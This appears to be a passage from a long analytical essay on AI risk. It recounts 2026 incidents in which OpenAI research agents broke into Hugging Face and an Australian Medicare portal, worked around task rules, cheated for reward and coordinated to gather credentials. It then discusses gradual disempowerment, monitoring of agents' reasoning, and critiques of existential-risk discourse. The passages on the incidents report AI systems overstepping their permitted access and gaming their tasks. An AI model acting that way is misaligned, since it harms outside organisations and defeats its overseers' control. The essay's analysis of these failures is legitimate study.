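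Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI got in touch the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and they found the connection on 20 July.

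OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he did not think OpenAI had acted maliciously, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident came to light only because of the review that followed. It involved a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website is run by Services Australia, which The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* describes as the agency at the heart of Robodebt.

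Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but there was no evidence it had seen patient records.

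OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

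### What OpenAI and the Australian government changed

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. It says it has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet and started using software to check agents' written reasoning during training and tests. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company also plans to change its training so that models earn less reward for cheating.

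OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and said it was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Faster notice helps victims respond to a hack but does not prevent one.

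Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and that the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 and is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, a step OpenAI says it would welcome.

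### Misalignment without superintelligence

One way to read these incidents is that the agents pursued goals their makers did not intend. OpenAI takes this view in its summary of the Hugging Face incident, which describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This reading requires only that the agents kept working towards a result by means their instructions ruled out, not that they had wishes of their own.

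The instructions are good evidence for this reading, because they told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and tried very hard to get round it, so OpenAI had not forgotten to tell them. The Medicare breach also fits, because that agent was asked to look up spending figures and had no instruction to hack anything.

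The way the agents cooperated was equally unplanned. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, but only through an official tool. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scoring. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with almost any goal have reason to gather resources, predicts part of this conduct. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it found a broad interest in getting credentials or infrastructure in 66. Some agents ended their own runs to help the group, which is consistent with Bostrom's view that survival is useful only when it serves a goal.

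Misalignment is a weaker explanation for why the agents' behaviour depended so much on their circumstances. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent). These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product could cut attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99 percent. The behaviour looks more like a tendency that emerges under particular conditions than a fixed goal that the agents would pursue anywhere.

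The misalignment reading also cannot explain several human decisions, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

### A failure of institutions

Other critics think these decisions matter most. They argue that firms, under pressure to make money, gave unreliable systems too much access and too little oversight. An essay in The Contrarian, a political newsletter, calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink". An accountability sink, a term from the writer Dan Davies, is an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody bears it. The essay argues that OpenAI spoke as if it had discovered a mysterious creature, when it should have admitted to building a weapon and committing a crime with it. ITWeb, a technology news site, similarly objects that the phrase "gone rogue" presents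 a failure of design or supervision as a story about a machine.

Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry sets the terms of the debate, which supports this reading. He quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that if we build regulations around a "future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". If people at AI companies are the accepted experts on an incident, they can choose which parts of it the public discusses.

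The institutional reading explains the missed warnings, the quick return to testing and the late email well. It also explains why outsiders were harmed. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and part of the damage from finding out fell on Hugging Face. In the Australian case, the agent got in through an old portal, nobody noticed, and the warning sat unread in an inbox.

Breakthrough Journal says the agents behaved as they did because they had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards, and because OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, vast computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. OpenAI's report supports much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward for the result.

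But this explains how the agents became misaligned, so it cannot show that they were aligned. A system that has learned to cheat is pursuing something its makers did not intend, even if their mistakes taught it to. Breakthrough Journal calls the concept of misalignment "incoherent" because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to solve a problem. *Aligned with Whom?* already distinguishes these failures, the first as one of social alignment and the second as one of direct alignment. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of both, since OpenAI did not want it and it harmed an outside company.

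Weak oversight alone does not explain the attack. A benefit office's fraud model on the same badly isolated server would have gone on scoring claims. ITWeb says people gave these systems their permissions and access, but the agents took a great deal of access that nobody had given them. The Contrarian asks why OpenAI chose to "aim that thing", but OpenAI had aimed it at practice programs. Breakthrough Journal says every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push their limits. That describes ExploitGym well, but a question about medical spending hardly sounds like such a test, even though OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time.

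The role of commercial pressure is the least certain part of this reading. A company competing with others may well restart its tests too soon, but OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not let them examine its safeguards or its own investigation. Holmes could show from official documents that the Australian government expected Robodebt to save money. Critics would need similar documents from OpenAI to show that competition led staff to keep the tests running.

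### What would separate the two readings

Both readings could be correct, since a company can both train and supervise a model badly. But they imply different results from changing only the training or only the supervision.

An independent laboratory could give models with different training the same impossible tasks, in the same sealed environment and under the same supervision. If models never rewarded for cheating reported that the task was broken, while the others tried to escape, the difference would lie in the models. If all of them tried to escape whenever supervision was weak, it would be a mistake to blame one company's training errors, and the case for strict containment would be stronger.

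OpenAI's preliminary experiments instead changed a model's instructions and software to see how its conduct changed. The hundredfold reduction is impressive, and it favours the institutional reading because OpenAI already had these measures and had not used them in the test. But its value depends on how many agents are running. If, for example, 2 percent of 50,000 agents would attack outside systems under the old conditions, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to 10. Even 10 could be too many, because in July a single agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them where hundreds of others could use them.

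METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's remedies would work. OpenAI has partly answered the first question. Its review of one training run found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Outsiders have not yet been able to check this properly, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

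To test the claim about commercial pressure, investigators would need emails and schedules showing who decided to continue on 27 June and restart on 7 July, and what deadlines they faced. A royal commission could demand such records from an Australian department. Sam Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry and sent Kwon instead.

### What incident reports leave out

Companies write many of these reports and control much of the evidence for the others. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. The Contrarian doubts that the investigators are neutral, because a METR leader expects AI to transform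 the world very soon. That belief might affect how she interprets an agent's motives, but is less likely to affect a count of messages.

A more serious problem is that nobody could read all the records in the time available. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They found that its descriptions of some of the agents' deceptions were too charitable.

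Early accounts were also wrong or incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but a month later Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described it as unintended. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appeared "entirely normal", but by November it had emerged that an agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute.

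Even accurate incident reports don't show how common incidents are. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This total counts organisations, so an attack by 700 agents on one company adds only one, and it leaves out breaches that nobody has noticed. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its old records, so the total may rise even if its agents now behave better.

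Comparing companies is difficult for the same reason. Anthropic, whose agents have hacked other organisations, told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. Its agents may behave better, they may have had fewer opportunities, or the search may have missed something. A random sample of agents that had a chance to break out would help, much as Sweden's random checks helped auditors judge its benefit model.

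The right denominator also depends on the question. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and only about 1,200 used the message board, which suggests that most stayed out of trouble. But 533 agents were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The full set of agents is the right denominator for measuring how often agents start to misbehave, and the 533 are the right one for measuring how far misbehaviour spreads once it starts.

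Supporters of the location claim can fairly point out that the known damage from these agents is small. They copied code and data and left other people to clean up, whereas a benefit office can stop paying someone's rent. Incident reports can support that comparison for the agents of 2026, but they cannot show how much damage more capable agents would do.

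## Theories that place extreme risk in institutions as well

People on both sides of this dispute tend to treat harm by institutions and the end of humanity as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recalls Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". Some authors reject this division and think an existential catastrophe could come about through institutions, either because AI gradually weakens them or because institutions stop needing the people they serve.

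### Small harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. In the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence takes the world's resources for its own goal. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

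The process starts with local trouble, such as an error in one AI model. The trouble spreads because banks, power grids and governments depend on one another, and people's responses can make it worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Eventually the society passes a threshold beyond which it can no longer correct itself.

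Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience. Each year AI-related disruptions remove 10 points and it rebuilds 8. After thirty years it has 40 left, and a crisis that removes 50 points, which it could have survived at the start, now destroys it. If it rebuilt 10 points a year instead, it would lose no resilience over time. The hypothesis therefore depends as much on how well people repair the damage as on how much damage AI does.

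Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

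Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the least secure part of her argument.

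### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures are currently "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want. Voting and consumer choice help keep them that way, and so, less visibly, does their dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and beliefs that destroy the communities holding them tend to die out with those communities. AI could weaken all of these constraints by doing the work and spreading the ideas itself.

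To illustrate their argument about the state, suppose a state collects 100 billion a year, with 80 billion from taxes on wages and workers' purchases and 20 billion from company profits.

1. The state has a selfish reason to keep its workers educated, healthy and fairly content, since a general strike would threaten 80 percent of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this kind of dependence did much to make states more inclusive.
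2. Companies replace most of their workers with AI because they would otherwise lose business to rivals that do. The state now collects 200 billion, of which 190 billion comes from profits, and a strike would threaten only 5 percent of its revenue.
3. The state uses the money to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people can no longer put much pressure on the state by withholding work or taxes, while the state can put pressure on them by withholding their payments.
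4. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army. Human officers could refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government had to avoid antagonising the families they came from. Neither limit applies to machines, which may also detect a protest before it grows.
5. Officials rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, which become too complicated for people to follow unaided. Elections continue, but they have little effect on what the state does.

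Each step saves money or helps a country keep up with its rivals, so none of this requires an AI that seeks power or a politician who wants to end democracy. The third step, paying everyone an income, is the most troubling because it is also the obvious remedy for the second. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who have lost their economic power would then depend entirely on the state's goodwill.

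Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Retired people also have considerable influence in many countries, though they do little paid work. Laws and votes can evidently protect people whose labour a state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the courts, ministries and police that uphold those laws still consist of people, and that no state has yet been able to do without nearly everyone at once.

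"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. It recommends taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. But the paper predicts that most limits on AI will be only stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up wealth that its rivals will take. It acknowledges that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment.

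### Obedient machines and dangerous knowledge

Better alignment might make some of these dangers worse. In *symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich argues that an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would give them so much power that someone would almost certainly abuse it catastrophically in time. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, summarises the outcomes Friederich fears as lasting totalitarianism and military catastrophe.

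The words "in time" matter because a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were only 1 percent a year, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 63 percent over a century and 95 percent over three. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, but a country that survived the first few decades might build better safeguards.

Friederich suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it over generations as a shared social project. The AGI would exist in symbiosis with people and form part of democratic institutions, but it would not be subservient to any operator. This would make it harder for a dictator to use, but it could also refuse instructions from an elected parliament, and Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to resist correction would apply to it. The proposal therefore accepts more risk from the machine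 in order to reduce the risk from whoever holds power.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks that too much of the debate is about whether people will keep control. He assumes superintelligence will arrive and argues that the basic danger is the power it confers, whether people or machines use it. Deeper knowledge of nature has good and bad uses that are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might find what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone.

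A company can train its model to refuse to help with such a weapon, but armies and criminals can build or modify their own models. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks alignment research speeds up the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which attracted heavy investment. He would prefer work on better institutions, defences against dangerous technology, or a pause.

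Nielsen's comparison with fire shows what such defences can involve. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause enormous damage. He cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about $328 billion in 2014, including $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses. Safe matches alone would not have been enough, because people also had to change how they built cities. The comparison supports his view that safety depends on a system's surroundings, but it also shows that societies can learn to live with a cheap and destructive technology. Nielsen worries that a recipe for ruin would leave no time to learn. His case for putting power at the centre depends heavily on whether such a recipe exists, which is unknown.

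### Sound institutions or a source of harm already

These authors agree with critical social theorists on several points. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who follow ordinary incentives to produce a disaster that none of them chose. Structural injustice, as Young describes it, can also arise without a culprit. Nielsen says that AI companies "manufacture" the belief that alignment is what matters most, which is close to Mühlhoff's complaint about ethicists. Kasirzadeh's list of harms includes surveillance and discriminatory profiling, which critics of welfare offices and borders also emphasise.

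Kulveit and colleagues differ from critical theorists such as Horkheimer in how they judge present institutions. They acknowledge that markets have supported human trafficking and that tobacco companies bent both law and culture to their interests, but their argument assumes that institutions mostly work for people now and might stop doing so. In a footnote they decline to argue about whether those institutions are "ethical or just". Horkheimer thought that abuses follow from the way a society is organised, so he would not have accepted that assumption. A critical theorist would also ask whose wants institutions serve. Markets respond to people with money, and Australia's government pursued benefit recipients for years over debts it had calculated unlawfully.

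The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* can help explain that treatment. Someone who lives on benefits already depends on the state for income and has little to withhold from it. If institutions serve people partly in proportion to the pressure those people can apply, they will look sound to a skilled worker and harmful to Dana, the office cleaner whose claim the benefit office closed. AI would then put most people in Dana's position. This reading brings the two sides closer, because the same cause accounts for present harm to a minority and possible future harm to everyone.

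The disagreement about remedies is harder to settle. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep people involved in running institutions. Robodebt partly supports this, since it removed the officers who had read each file. But people also designed the scheme and hid the legal advice against it, so human involvement doesn't guarantee decent treatment. If AI stopped improving, gradual disempowerment would become much less likely, but that wouldn't prevent Dana from losing her flat.

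Friederich and Nielsen also rely on institutions that critical theorists distrust. Nielsen credits the rule of law and democracy with helping people survive their growing power to destroy, and he wants stronger institutions outside the AI companies. He mentions "provably beneficial surveillance" as one idea that people with similar aims are exploring. McQuillan thinks the state's own offices do the damage, so he would ask who benefits from the surveillance and who verifies that it is beneficial.

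### Present suffering and its future effects

Critics of existential-risk research may object that these theories still judge present suffering by what it leads to. Kasirzadeh's proposals are open to this objection. She wants researchers to study how social harms compound into existential ones as closely as they study the failures of a superintelligence. As an example of research on social harm, she cites the study of an American health model that passed over sicker Black patients. On the accumulative hypothesis, such a model matters if it erodes trust enough to weaken society. That reason for concern would disappear if the patients kept trusting their hospitals, even though they would be just as ill.

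Kasirzadeh can answer that a harm's contribution to collapse is an additional reason to prevent it and does not cancel the original one. This is true, and her hypothesis is consistent with suffering mattering in itself. The objection is stronger against her monitoring proposal, in which a network of oversight bodies would watch for accumulated disruptions approaching a critical threshold. Officials with limited staff could follow that plan faithfully and still neglect a severe injustice because it was stable and affected only a few thousand poor people.

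In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that these scenarios leave out politics. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he expects conflict and organised resistance to change society's course. He also points out that people respond to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore disrupt society before AI itself does.

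Some evidence from welfare offices supports Jedlička. A Dutch court ended SyRI after campaigners sued, and Sweden withdrew its parental benefit model after critical reporting and a regulator's inquiry. He overstates his case slightly, since Kasirzadeh's surveillance example includes resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why attempts to stop the process might fail. They could add that judges, campaigners and regulators are the kind of people whose influence they expect to shrink. But given these cases, anyone who forecasts a steady decline needs to explain why such opposition would stop working.

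### If a sudden catastrophe comes first

Alignment researchers may accept everything in *Gradual Disempowerment* and still treat the risk it describes as a lower priority. They might argue that if a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone within ten years, preventing that is more urgent than preventing the gradual decay of democracy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a middle position in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks things could go wrong earlier and faster in other ways, but that gradual disempowerment is a major problem even if we avoid them.

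A risk that comes later can still be the larger one. Suppose the chance of a sudden catastrophe is 20 percent, and the chance of gradual disempowerment is 30 percent if no sudden catastrophe happens. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment is then 30 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 24 percent, which makes it the larger risk. People would still have good reason to work on the sudden risk first if they could do more about it, or if the gradual one could safely wait. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it can, because each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist.

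The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes raised a related objection to Nielsen, arguing that if one superintelligence ends up dominating the world, aligning it really is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making such a system safe, and that companies will pay for plenty of alignment work anyway because customers want well-behaved products. His reply is persuasive about chatbots but weaker for dangerous failures that customers never see. OpenAI missed several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

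### Models of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence that workers are safe. The model assumes full automation, so it is not evidence that this will happen. A version of their paper, *Position* (2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report an experiment.

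*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns part of the argument into a flowchart that runs from more capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford to survive. The flowchart helps governments see where they could intervene, for instance by making sure people's basic needs are met after they lose their jobs, but it does not measure how likely each step is.

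*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses linked equations to simulate how humans could gradually lose the capacity to govern. In the model, governments put visible emergencies ahead of slow, hidden dangers. They move their experts to the latest crisis, lose the ability to plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI because people now seem slow. In the simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but does not prevent it.

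Those figures are not forecasts. They come from a single-author workshop paper by Sahoo about a world that already has AGI. The model assumes a threshold below which institutions lack the resources to rebuild their expertise, so its results can't show whether real institutions have one. Governments do sometimes rebuild a neglected agency after a disaster. The simulation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Someone who doubts the result can check how quickly real agencies lose expertise and what resources they need to restore it.

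Researchers could test the underlying claim without waiting for AGI. If states serve people because they need them, governments that rely less on taxes from wages over time should gradually spend less on education or restrict political rights, compared with similar governments whose sources of revenue have not changed. Historical records on oil states could provide a partial test, since those states still needed people to serve as judges and soldiers. Kasirzadeh also says researchers still need to validate the accumulative hypothesis, and proposes simulations and a search for early signs that a society is losing its ability to recover.

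## What studies of papers, policies and funding show

Critics who think superintelligence is remote have to explain why so many powerful people talk about it. A common answer is that the talk serves those people's interests, as James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues at length in an essay for Noema. Other researchers have studied academic papers, policies and donations that could support or undermine this answer.

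### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

O'Sullivan argues that company heads who warn of superintelligence present themselves as the people best placed to keep it safe. They say this requires a great deal of capital, little regulation and control over the important decisions, all of which would also help them make money. He adds that forecasting AGI in five to twenty years is convenient because that is soon enough to justify investment now but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

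O'Sullivan also describes how such talk spreads, as Jon Elster's objection requires. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible through careful calculation, paid for research on AI safety. The organisations they supported advised governments, and some of their members took government jobs. Young researchers chose their topics according to what was being funded.

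O'Sullivan's main example of corporate behaviour is less convincing. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence serves power but that companies set it aside when it conflicts with profit. His theory would fit whether companies acted on their warnings or ignored them, so the episode cannot test it. The episode does suggest that a board with a mission to protect humanity had little control over the company once a lot of money was at stake.

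### What 81 academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academics write about AI and human extinction. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates and screened the abstracts of the rest, which left 110 papers. They dropped another 29 as unsuitable during a closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

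Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. Many also connect the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and one predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The papers often switch from AI to AGI without defining AGI or explaining how AI would lead to it. These are fair criticisms of those papers, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a conscious machine.

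Many papers also calculate probabilities. One concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that AI agents built on language models could help reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise and make the researchers who calculate them look like experts on the future.

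Almost none of the papers discuss the social and material conditions in which AI develops, such as investment, computer chips, politics and who owns the infrastructure. This is the most important finding for critics of existing institutions. Among the few exceptions, Thorstad argues that physical limits and slower progress in hardware will hold AI back, and Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI to a market economy given the single goal of earning a return on capital. Ted Chiang similarly compares such an AI to a corporation.

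The omission matters more for some claims than for others. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive should account for how quickly companies can build chip factories and power stations, but arguments about whether an intelligent machine would resist being switched off can reasonably leave out who owns the data centre.

The review leaves out most of the books, reports and preprints in which people argue about superintelligence, including Bostrom's book. Bareis and colleagues chose the databases because they expected peer review to ensure better arguments, and they acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere. Their search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is mostly about institutions, and the 2026 incidents with AI agents. The review mostly uses "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether a habit appears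 in 30 of the papers or 60.

The review also cannot show that research on extinction displaced research on present harm, because it selected papers on extinction. Testing for displacement would require counting papers on both subjects over several years and finding out what their authors had worked on before.

### Three pictures of AI risk in policy

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups, using one text for each. A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, represents critics of present harm.

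In all three texts, the future depends on whether people adopt the recommended remedy. MIRI expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Andreessen expects abundance if governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities take power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three leave too little room for adjusting policy as evidence comes in.

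They then looked for signs of these ideas in policy. They see the influence of critics who focus on present harm in the European Union's AI Act, and a concern with powerful future systems in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order set extra duties for models whose training passed a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Rotterdam's welfare model is far too small to reach it. If each of the model's 500 decision trees applied ten tests, scoring all 30,000 recipients would take about 150 million steps, and 10^26 is more than 600 million billion times as many. Training 500 small trees would also take very little computing by comparison. O'Sullivan notes that the order also mentioned discrimination and labour, though its strongest duties were for the largest models.

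O'Sullivan says the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute centres on extreme, hypothetical risks, while Oldenburg and Papyshev think it balances those risks with present harms, including bias. In February 2025 the British government renamed the institute and said it would not focus on bias, which supports O'Sullivan's reading. But the institute works on crime and cyberattacks, which are not hypothetical risks.

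The two academic studies disagree about the United States. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen and others with ties to Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, in which he treats concern about existential risk as an enemy of progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev more convincingly describe President Trump's first AI order of 2025 as accelerationist. If they are right, the most powerful government in the field moved away from the view that AI threatens human extinction, while many people in the industry were still promoting it.

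One text per group is a small sample, and DAIR's text is more about how to do research than about risk. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers. If a law resembles a manifesto, the manifesto may have influenced the law, both may have drawn on the same earlier ideas, or two groups may have reached the same conclusion independently. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a larger study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which different groups described the problems of AI differently. That study is useful evidence about what people asked for, but it does not show whose arguments changed lawmakers' minds.

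### The ideological origins of AGI

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), their 2024 paper in *First Monday* drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

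Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism. They also find that the movements share a preoccupation with IQ, religious patterns of utopia and apocalypse, and support from the same few billionaires. In their view, people who hope AGI will bring paradise and people who fear it will end humanity belong to the same tradition. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes their conclusion that the movement to build AGI uses "the language of 'safety'" to avoid accountability.

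Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is least useful for explaining policy disagreements. Gebru and Torres list both Andreessen and Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy donor, among the billionaires associated with these ideas, yet Andreessen opposes restrictions on AI while Tallinn funds work on speed limits and off-switches. Their shared intellectual background cannot explain this difference. Gebru and Torres also accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, so the beliefs of a few leaders may explain why a laboratory exists but not why an engineer works there.

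Their best argument for caution, which does not depend on this history, is in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They say engineers can evaluate a system built for specific tasks but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Amsterdam's welfare model had a single task, so the city could establish that it performed badly. Nobody can list everything people might ask an AGI to do. MIRI would probably agree, since an untestable system is also a reason to fear extinction.

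Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds a value judgement in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which included failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. Grba points out that this puts a fair and sustainable society that never made major technological advances in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Many people would reject that comparison, but they could remove this part of the definition and still worry about extinction.

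### Who pays for AI safety research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives the most detailed recent figures on philanthropic funding, though many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
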